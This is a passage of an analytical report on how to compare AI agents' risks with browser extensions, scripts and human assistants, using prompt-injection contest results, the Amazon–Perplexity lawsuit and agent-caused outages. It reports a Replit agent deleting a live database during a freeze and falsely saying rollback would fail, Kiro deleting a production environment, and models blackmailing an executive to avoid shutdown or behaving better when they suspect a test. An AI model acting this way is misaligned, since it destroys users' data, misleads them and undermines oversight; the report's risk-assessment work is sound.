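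Comparing an agent with browser extensions requires knowing how often the agent reads planted instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it reads five a year and that the owner's ordinary extensions together have a 1 in 20 (0.05) chance of turning malicious in a year. Attackers would hijack the agent about 0.56 times a year at a success rate of 11.2%, and about 0.07 times at 1.4%. At the lower rate, the agent would be about as likely to cause trouble as the extensions. If it read fifty planted instructions a year, attackers would hijack it about 0.7 times, fourteen times the figure for the extensions. So a falling success rate may not reduce the risk if attackers start planting more instructions.

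Permissions alone can't show how much risk an agent adds. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same three tools, for listing, reading and writing files in a simulated office. A simulated employee first asked for harmless edits and later for a dangerous one, such as a change that weakened an approval rule. The test counted a failure only if the file ended up in an unsafe state. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 20.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 92.9%, even though both had the same permissions.

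The dangerous request came from the agent's own user, so these rates resemble what could happen if a careless or dishonest employee had an agent, and they don't measure prompt injection. The software around the model also affected the rates. In one setup, GPT-5.3 failed only 3.8% of the time, but it also did less of the harmless work, and Bisconti and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is safe only in a trivial sense.

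### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute over Perplexity's Comet browser made the choice of baseline a legal question. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that, before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. A user-agent string is a line of text that identifies a program to a website. Amazon's complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, alleges that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome and "covertly poses as a human customer". In a letter shortly before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) argued that the way Comet identified itself interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks, and cited reports that prompt injection worked on Comet.

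Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied that only users of its Comet browser had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a temporary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* objects that her opinion ignored what was new about the case, which is that an agent acts as the user's delegate as well as collecting data.

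The most detailed case for treating Comet as a browser is in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Firefox maker Mozilla and others. It divides Comet into an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Like Chrome and Firefox, the browser stores the user's password on her device and keeps her logged in with a cookie.

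This is a convincing description of access, and about the strongest case for the equal-access premise. But Firefox has traditionally had nothing like the component on Perplexity's servers, which, according to the brief itself, works out what actions would carry out the user's request. That component makes the choices, even though it never contacts Amazon.

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy", he said, according to Brittain's *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*. Another judge wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent.

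On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the order against Perplexity. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions, but they don't communicate with Amazon's servers. The assistant can't be the one accessing Amazon because the law is about access by persons, and the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could make ordinary users liable to prosecution. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon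 to block Perplexity's Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

A seller of agents who cited the federal court's ruling as a finding that an agent is just a browser would be overstating it. The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws. It declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that it also left open cases in which a developer has a different degree of control over its agent.

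The legal test doesn't track risk very well either. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. A company that moved the browser from the customer's computer to its own servers might lose a case like this one, although the same model would still order the same wrong blender. EFF, which welcomed the ruling, considered questions about AI "intent" irrelevant to the case. They were irrelevant to who accessed the server, but for a customer who wants to know what an agent might order in her name, its tendency to choose things she didn't ask for matters more than the route the data takes.

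Calling the agent her browser may also leave her with more of the responsibility. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on the ruling in McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what this means for Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them.

Amazon has since filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint, filed on September 21, 2026, accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends heavily on which computer communicates with which, so new facts about the servers could matter a good deal. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. Amazon's spokesperson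 compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

The same kind of shopping agent has been compared with a browser, a delivery app and a person holding someone else's key. Amazon and Perplexity each prefer the comparison that suits their business. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its store, and Perplexity says that Amazon wants customers to see its advertising.

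The argument about the user-agent string matters for measurement, whoever wins. If agents identify themselves as Chrome, Amazon can't easily compare how often agents and people place mistaken or fraudulent orders, and Perplexity can't use that comparison in its defence. But a site that can recognise agents can also block them for purely commercial reasons, so Perplexity has some grounds for not wanting its agent to be recognised.

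### What to use each baseline for

An employer choosing an email agent could use the email client as the baseline for data access. For each, the employer would list which companies hold a copy of the mail, how long they keep it, and how many accounts an intruder could enter with the credentials stored in one place. An agent that keeps nothing after each task could expose less data than an old client with ten years of mail on an unencrypted laptop.

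The extension is a better baseline for the supply chain, meaning everyone who can change what the program does. The employer would ask who can publish an update, who checks it, and how quickly the maker can withdraw a bad one. The employer should count a new model as an update and each skill as an extra program. An agent from one careful company, with no skills installed, might pose less supply-chain risk than a browser with a dozen extensions from hobbyists.

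The employer can't use either program to estimate how often the agent will obey text planted by a stranger or delete the wrong things. The agent's maker can supply test results on planted text, preferably for the exact model and settings the employer would use. The employer could measure mistaken deletions by running the agent on a copy of a real, full-sized mailbox with sending switched off.

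## Scripts and office automation bots as the baseline

An email client waits for its owner to click, so it is a poor guide to what software does unattended. Offices have long used other programs that do run unattended. The simplest is a script, a list of commands that a computer runs in order. Robotic process automation (RPA) is similar but works through the same screens and accounts that the staff use. An employee does a task once while the RPA program records her clicks and typing, or a developer lists the steps, and the bot then repeats the task as often as the company likes.

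*ProAgent* (2023) explains that one attraction of RPA is that it needs no changes to a company's existing software. A bot can type into a twenty-year-old accounting program just as a clerk does. But according to *Explainable Behavior Cloning* (2024), bots often follow hard-coded rules that cope badly with unusual cases and redesigned screens. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) cites research in which RPA lowered the error rate on routine tasks. In the same research, agents adapted better to changing screens but could cost more to run.

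A bot that enters and approves payments needs the same permissions as an agent doing that job, so a company that has used such bots for years could fairly ask why it should worry more about an agent.

### An invoice with no order number

Suppose a company gets 10,000 invoices a year. For each one, a bot copies the supplier's name, the amount and the order number into the accounting program, then clicks "approve". One day a supplier leaves out the order number.

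If the bot's developer anticipated this, the bot stops and puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. Otherwise, it may copy whatever is in the usual place, such as the invoice date, and do the same with every later invoice from that supplier. The mistakes accumulate quickly, but they are all alike, so a clerk who finds one can find the rest with a search.

An agent told to enter and approve the invoices would probably improvise. It might search the company's mail, find two open orders from that supplier for similar amounts, and pick the more recent one. If that is the wrong order, the accounting program will contain a plausible but incorrect number, and people may not notice the mistake until the supplier bills for the other order.

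Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 invoices a year lack a number. If the bot stops each time, a clerk spends six minutes on each invoice, or 20 hours a year, and gets 2 of them wrong. The agent handles all 200 alone and gets 8 wrong. If each wrong entry costs $100 to sort out, the agent's six extra mistakes cost $600, the same as 20 hours of the clerk's time at $30 an hour. But if the bot has no check and enters all 200 wrongly, the agent is far better. Whether an agent is "no worse than our bot" therefore depends on how carefully somebody built the bot.

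### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026 Amazon used a version of the comparison argument to defend its own agent. The Financial Times had reported on an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said that in mid-December engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" the system ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS had treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions. No second person had to approve the changes, although AWS normally required this.

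Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said an engineer's role (a named set of permissions) was misconfigured, and that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It added that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the outage. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers use.

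TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error but says that no person did in this case.

### Three claims in Amazon's reply

Amazon's reply combines three claims that each need different evidence: that the same harm was possible without AI, that it was just as likely without AI, and that the permissions caused it.

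The equal-access premise, that someone with the engineer's role could have deleted the environment by hand or with a script, probably holds here. Amazon needs to show only this to establish that the harm was possible. The role's settings would prove it, but Amazon described the problem without publishing them. Still, its critics accept the premise, and it fits the Financial Times account, in which Kiro had the engineer's own permissions.

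However, "any developer tool" covers very different tools. A script normally deletes an environment only if somebody wrote a command to delete it, and a colleague can read that command before the script runs. If the Financial Times account is right, Kiro came up with the deletion while it was working. Either tool could have caused the same outage, but reading the instructions beforehand would have been much more likely to catch the deletion in a script.

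The claim about likelihood is harder to establish. An event is possible if its probability is above zero, so an engineer who would delete the environment once in a million changes and an agent that would do so once in a thousand both "could" do it. To compare them, Amazon would have to count the outages caused by agents and by people, and divide each count by the number of similar changes made with similar permissions. These invented figures show why one outage can't settle the matter:

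| Who made the changes | Changes | Outages | Outages per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers by hand | 200,000 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Agents, if seldom used | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Agents, if often used | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

The agents' single outage makes them look fifty times as dangerous as the engineers in one case and half as dangerous in the other. Gizmodo's reply has the same gap, because people have also caused many outages. With so few outages, even the correct rates would be very uncertain.

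Amazon addressed likelihood when it said it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", as quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, but it gave no data that outsiders could check. The reliability of this statement depends on how hard Amazon looked for such evidence. AWS never published its internal report on the December outage, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

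Even counting the outages requires a judgement about which ones to blame on AI. In March 2026 Amazon discussed several outages of its shopping site and said that none involved code written by AI. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause of that outage "unrelated to AI". A count that includes bad advice from AI would include this outage, but a count limited to AI-written code would not. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the phrase was gone before the meeting the document was written for.

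Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, harshly criticizes Amazon's replies. But in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) also doubts that Amazon's outages are unusually frequent or severe, and admits that anecdotes are not data. So neither Amazon nor its critics have shown whether Kiro was more likely than an engineer to cause the December outage. A direct test would be to give the same fault to twenty engineers and twenty fresh runs of the agent, each on a separate copy of the system, and count how many in each group delete their copy.

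To support its claim about the cause, Amazon would have to show that the outage would not have happened with the right permissions. This is quite plausible, since a narrower role might have blocked the deletion. But if Kiro had corrected one setting instead of deleting everything, the excessive permissions would have done no harm that day. The outage required both the permissions and Kiro's choice to delete, so evidence about the permissions can't show that the choice was irrelevant. Logs of what Kiro was asked to do and what it did would help, but Amazon has not released any.

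It still makes practical sense to concentrate on permissions, because a company can change them in an afternoon. Kyler Middleton, an engineer, told TechTarget that nothing should have that much access to production without peer review, "AI or not".

Companies add checks after human mistakes too, so the new safeguard doesn't establish what caused the outage, though The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile with an explanation based on user error. "Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague checks who gets access, which would address the misconfigured role, or checks each change, which would also catch a bad choice by an agent.

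### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software without discretion can do far more damage than Kiro reportedly did. Two months earlier, a failure of Amazon's own automation disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services for 15 hours, according to Engadget. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, is a more extreme case.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the disaster to code in this program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A counter was meant to stop this code once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old code's on-switch, but a technician missed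 one of the eight servers.

When the market opened on August 1, customers' orders switched on the old code on that server. With no working counter, it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, and Knight lost over $460 million. Only the staff exercised any discretion that morning. While trying to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old code there too.

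Scripts can do serious harm. Speed, repetition and the lack of a limit were enough to cause Knight Capital's trading losses, and an agent that reads and reasons before each step might well have been too slow to cause the same damage.

But trading software is an awkward precedent for arguing that agents need no separate treatment. Since 2010 an SEC rule has required brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and cap their financial exposure. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Regulators accept fast trading programs on the condition that brokers limit them. If the acceptance premise rests on programs like these, an agent should have to meet a similar condition, such as a cap on how many records it can delete in an hour. The SEC also found that a written procedure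 for "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the disaster, and Amazon's peer review is a similar remedy.

### The Replit database

There is a clearer case of an agent deleting something important from July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent told him that rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

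A script scheduled for that day would also have run despite a freeze announced in words. But its owner would have known this and switched it off, whereas people expect an agent to follow written instructions. Lemkin's safeguard, like Summer Yue's for her inbox, worked only if the model followed it.

The false statement about the rollback has no close equivalent in a script either. A script that fails may print an error message or nothing, but it doesn't make a confident, false claim about the backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but models produce such explanations afterwards, in answer to a question, so they are poor evidence of what went wrong.

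Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced better rollbacks, a planning-only mode for the agent, and the automatic separation of test databases from live ones. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying the separation was meant to prevent such deletions "categorically". This supports Amazon's emphasis on permissions, because a company can block a harmful action without improving the model.

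### When a script is a fair baseline

A script or bot is a fair baseline for an agent if the task is fixed, the inputs are known and the permissions are the same. For example, the task might be to copy five exchange rates from a central bank's website into a spreadsheet every morning. The agent has almost nothing to decide, and anyone can compare its error rate with the script's by checking each spreadsheet against the website.

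An agent and the bot it is compared with should have the same permissions in practice as well as formally. A bot that logs in as a clerk has all her permissions, but its steps use only a few of them. If no step deletes anything, the bot should make almost no harmful deletions, unless a redesigned screen puts "delete" where "save" used to be. An agent with the same login could request any action her account allows. For a fair comparison, the company would have to give the agent only the tools it needs for the bot's steps.

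*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the Kiro team's agent, which investigates alarms in live systems and recommends what to do, while an engineer makes the decision. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. A monitoring script with read access is a reasonable baseline for the damage the read-only calls can do directly. It is a worse baseline for the recommendations, since bad advice can lead an engineer to break something, as it did at Amazon's shopping site. The high share of read-only calls also doesn't show that the risk is small, because a single call among the other 3.1% could be enough to delete an environment.

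Where a script is a fair baseline, a company often has little reason to pay for an agent, because the script can do the job for less. Agents are more useful for the cases where a bot would stop. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes established robotic process automation (RPA) platforms that let a customer insert an AI agent as one step in a workflow, for example to draft replies to customers. A company that says it has used bots safely for ten years may therefore have had an agent inside one of them for the last year, in which case only the first nine years are evidence of how the fixed steps performed on their own. The company should compare the agent's step with whoever did that work before. For example, if a clerk used to handle invoices without an order number, the clerk's mistakes on them are the baseline for the agent's.

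## Human assistants as the baseline

A human assistant is the only one of the usual baselines that has discretion. Like an AI agent, she has to interpret instructions such as "deal with the routine mail". She can misread them, and a stranger can trick her into acting against her employer. A comparison therefore has to count the assistant's bad choices as well as the agent's.

### Sharing secrets with an assistant

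In *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, published early in 2026, Brandon Wang defended giving an agent extensive access by comparing it with his personal assistant. She works abroad and he has never met her in person, but she has his credit card details, access to his calendar and his family's passport numbers. He trusts her partly because she has earned it and partly because she couldn't do her job otherwise. He writes that "all delegation involves risk". She could run off with the card, someone could steal her computer, or an impostor could talk her into giving away information. With OpenClaw he trades those risks for prompt injection, model errors, his own configuration mistakes and the unpredictability of a new technology.

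The comparison with a human assistant is a good answer to anyone who thinks that sensible people never hand their secrets to something that could misuse them. It doesn't show that the agent's risk is about as large as the assistant's, and Wang doesn't say so. He calls the two sets of risks "completely different" and thinks the decision depends on whether the value justifies the risk. If he is right that the risks are so different, the comparison loses much of its appeal, because few of the unknowns cancel out. The chance that an assistant steals a card has little in common with the chance that an agent obeys a planted instruction, so someone would have to estimate each separately.

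Two premises of the comparison also look weak in his own case. His agent can log into his bank and read his texted security codes, and he doesn't mention giving his assistant access to either. He also seems to still employ her, in which case he now has both sets of risks. For the many people who have never had an assistant, the realistic alternative to an agent is doing the errands themselves.

In other ways his agent has less freedom than a person would. It runs on a separate machine, has no access to his email and can't send a text message until he approves it. But he was surprised by how quickly he wanted to give it more access, so a comparison made in the first week may not hold for long.

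### What restrains a human assistant

People accept the risk of using a human assistant partly because incentives, monitoring and penalties restrain her. Economists study these restraints in principal-agent theory, which is about delegating work to someone who has her own interests and knows things that the person she works for (the principal) doesn't. The law of agency sets out the duties the two owe each other. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this theory and agency law to AI agents and concludes that the usual restraints may work poorly on them.

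An employer's first protection is selection, through interviews, references and a trial month. An agent has no former employers to call, but an employer could test it on a thousand simulated mailboxes before giving it access to a real one, which would be too much to ask of a human applicant. Selection could therefore work better for agents than for people, provided the tests resemble the job more closely than Summer Yue's small test mailbox did. However, the agent's maker may replace the model after the trial, and a model the employer hasn't tested would then have the same access.

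Wages, reputation and fear of punishment all work by giving the assistant something to lose. A purely selfish assistant would steal only if

G > q × L

where G is what she gains, q is the chance that she gets caught, and L is what getting caught would cost her in lost wages, bad references and legal trouble. Suppose she could take $5,000, would have a 50% chance of getting caught, and would then lose $40,000. Her expected loss is $20,000, so stealing doesn't pay.

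L is roughly zero for an AI agent. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots "don't necessarily care about money", and it is also unclear how prison could deter one. But G is roughly zero too, because the agent has no use for $5,000. Kolt argues that the usual problem with people is motivation, while with AI agents it is often competence. Giving an agent its own money to lose could backfire by creating the conflict of interest that penalties are supposed to control.

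The missing penalties matter more when a criminal is involved. He would have to offer the assistant in this example more than $20,000 and hope that she doesn't report him, but he can misuse the agent without paying it anything if it follows an instruction he has planted.

The agent's maker does have a reputation to lose, and Kolt cites work suggesting that makers may care about it a lot. But that reputation depends on how well the product serves customers in general, so one customer's lost contract would hardly affect it. The same loss could leave a human assistant without a reference.

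The law also protects the employer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that an assistant acting as a legal agent owes her employer a duty of loyalty, so he doesn't have to list everything she must not do. If she breaks that duty, he can sue her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) finds that OpenClaw closely fits the long-standing legal definition of an agent, because the user delegates a goal, the software chooses the method and the consequences fall on the user. But nobody can sue OpenClaw, and its duty to the user is "ultimately a system prompt", a standing instruction to the model. A user who loses money would have to pursue the maker or any criminal involved, or bear the loss.

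The law of agency also distinguishes an assistant's abilities from her authority. Wang's assistant has what she needs to book a flight to Lisbon in his name, but she has no authority to book one for a friend. When instructions are unclear, she must work out what her principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask. This takes common sense, and how much an agent has depends on the model. Wang complains that OpenClaw lacks the "human circuit breaker" that makes people wonder whether they are trying too hard. OpenClaw's persistence mostly wasted his time and money, but the same trait helped Claude Mythos 5 publish its malicious package.

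A human assistant's slowness also protects the employer. An assistant who misunderstands "clear out what I don't need" might delete ten messages a minute. At that rate, emptying a mailbox of 6,000 would take her ten hours, and someone would probably stop her within the first few. Kolt points out that agents' speed and scale make them expensive to monitor. But of the restraints that agents lack, slowness is the easiest to replace, since software can limit an agent to fifty deletions an hour. Software can also keep a complete record of what the agent did, which few human assistants do.

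### Phishing emails and planted instructions

Both people and agents fall for deceptive messages. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at a large Californian healthcare organisation with 19,789 employees. The share who clicked on the link ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained staff than among untrained staff.

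*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks for her urgent emails, and a planted instruction has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

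It is tempting to conclude that agents are harder to fool than hospital staff, but the percentages measure different things:

| | Hospital staff | Agents in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Clicking on a link | Carrying out the harmful action, usually while hiding it from the user |
| Who wrote the messages | A training company, with ten emails for everyone | Contestants competing for $40,000 |
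| What the attacker knew | Roughly what such employees care about | The whole conversation and the exact action to trigger |
| What the percentage is a share of | People who received the email | Attempts, including ones the attacker was still refining |

The stricter definition of failure and the inclusion of rough drafts lower the agents' rate, while the attackers' skill and inside knowledge raise it, so we can't say which side the mismatch favours. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, not as the frequency of real attacks. The same caution applies to the attack rates for browser agents.

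Other studies make agents look far worse than people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that 9% to 20% of people fall for phishing in controlled simulations, while email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. The second figure comes from agents whose standing instructions the researchers had optimised to make them fail, so a fair human baseline would be employees whose boss had told them to trust everything.

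An agent's rate also depends heavily on which emails the researchers use, so an employer learns very little about an agent from a perfect score on phishing emails from public collections. In *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), six agents caught every such email. The researchers then wrote emails tailored to fool agents and tried them on nine other agents. Four of those caught fewer than 10% and complied with more than 45%, where complying meant choosing to click, choosing to hand over information or drafting an unsafe reply. The other five did much better, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the original six, caught every phishing email written to fool any of the six.

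A better method is to give people and agents the same test. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) did this with 700 tasks on websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that trick visitors into things like paying for shipping they didn't want. The tricks worked on people 31% to 33% of the time and on the six agents 55% to 79% of the time. Neither people nor agents made those mistakes on versions of the generated sites without the tricks, so the tricks caused them. People did worse than the best agent on hidden extras, such as items already added to the basket, falling for them 54.5% of the time compared with 50% for the agent.

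*SusBench* (2025) also compared people with agents on deceptive designs. Its 29 people and five agents avoided the tricks about equally well, but a study with so few people could easily have missed a moderate difference. The two studies used different sites and agents. Both tested agents from 2025, so their results provide little evidence about the agents on sale now.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

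Phishing tests are about outsiders, but Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) examined what models might do to their own employers. Researchers put each model in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to Fortune (2025).

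These rates don't predict how often an agent would blackmail anyone in a real office. Fortune quotes the researchers as saying they deliberately limited the options and forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm". Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. Its model misbehaved less when its output described the situation as a test than when its output described it as real.

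The law firm DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) observes that employees have always been tempted to use immoral means to reach their goals. Many people might also do what the models did in a story written to make blackmail attractive, but as far as is known nobody has put people through the same scenarios, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 96%. Getting one would be difficult because a volunteer playing an employee knows she won't really lose her job, so her answer would show how she plays the part. A real employee also has options that the story leaves out, such as phoning a colleague or looking for another job.

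Some newer models do much better. *From 8B to Frontier* describes a test of 22 models on blackmail, leaking secrets and letting an executive die. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted harmfully in at most 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94%. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never blackmailed but leaked secrets 49% of the time, so a model that behaves well in one scenario may not in another.

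According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on Anthropic's evaluation. This is real progress, but Sonnet 4.6 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test, so its score may partly reflect how well it spots tests. Training can also improve the score without improving much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training older Claude models on cases like the test raised their scores on it but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described other failures by leading models in autonomous roles, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

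The blackmail scenario also provides some evidence on whether agents respond to the threat of getting caught. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* reports an experiment that told three models how likely an audit was, from 0% to 95%. As the stated chance rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, even though the audit carried no penalty. Such warnings don't work on every model. In *From 8B to Frontier*, DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs when told that a compliance team would review its actions and in 98% when told that nobody would. GPT-4.1's rate was 24 points lower when it expected a review, but it was still 71%. The drop may not reflect anything like fear, because a model could also read the sentence about a review as a hint to behave.

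### Agents as insiders and new hires

Security teams call anyone who already has legitimate access an "insider", and many now include AI agents. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which 78% counted AI agents and other machine accounts as part of insider risk. On average, 43% of insider incidents came from careless staff, 29% from deliberate abuse by staff, and 28% from AI or other autonomous systems.

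As with Amazon's outages, these shares mean little unless we know how much of the work agents do. If agents did 10% of the work, they would cause about 3.5 times as many incidents as people for the same amount of work. If they did half, they would cause fewer than half as many. The shares are also respondents' estimates, and Trellix sells security products.

Treating agents as insiders has clear advantages. Schuett (2026) points out in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* that agents can hold legitimate credentials and improvise, so keeping strangers out of the network isn't enough. Like any employee, an agent should have its own account, only the permissions its job requires, and someone who can cut off its access. If it works under an employee's login, nobody can tell afterwards which of them deleted a file.

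But companies designed their insider-threat programmes around people. An investigator might look for an employee with gambling debts, a grudge or a habit of logging in at three in the morning. An agent has no personal finances to check, and working at that hour may be normal for it. Pogorelec also reports that companies take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. An agent that deletes one message every five seconds would delete 10,800 in those 15 hours.

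Another popular approach is to treat the agent as a new hire. Wang repeats the advice to handle AI like a junior engineer, which means going through the plan together and watching the first attempts closely. This is sensible because it delays dangerous permissions until the owner has seen some work. But he goes too far when he says that a corrected agent "won't make that mistake again". A correction helps only if the software saves it and gives it to the model when it is needed, and Yue's agent seems to have lost her most important instruction. An employer can also replace a careless assistant with a more careful one, whereas a new copy of the same model will probably make the same mistakes.

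### Testing people and agents on the same work

To find out whether an agent is riskier than a human assistant, an employer would need to give both the same mailbox, instructions, permission to send and delete messages, and planted messages. If the assistant may phone her boss when something looks odd, the agent should be able to ask too, and any company spam filter that normally protects her should protect both.

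The baseline should use the people who would otherwise do the work, with their usual training, pay and time pressure. Students paid a few dollars may click carelessly because they have nothing at stake, while security experts would make almost any agent look bad by comparison. If most buyers of the agent have no assistant, the test should use those buyers themselves, tired after a day of other work.

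The employer has to define a failure before the test begins and use the same definition for people and agents. The employer should count clicking on a link separately from sending out a password. Whoever scores the results shouldn't know whether a person or an agent handled each mailbox. Including a version without any tricks, as Cuvin and colleagues did, also helps separate people who were fooled from people who couldn't do the task anyway.

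Estimating how often human assistants cause rare disasters takes many trials. If nobody fails in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). That is 10% after 30 trials, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A hundred emails handled by one assistant provide less evidence about assistants in general than one email handled by each of a hundred assistants, because one person's habits affect all her answers. The employer should report how much assistants differ as well as their average failure rate, since an agent could be safer than the typical assistant and still be much worse than the one he already has.

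## Many copies and more use: from one agent to a population

An agent can make every task safer and still increase the total harm if people use it for more tasks. If an agent halves the risk per task and its owner then delegates five times as many tasks, the total risk is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times what it was. To keep the total unchanged, the agent would have to cut the risk per task by 80%. The comparison argument avoids this problem only because its substitution premise includes the assumption that people use the agent about as much as whatever it replaced.

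### Do agents replace work or add to it?

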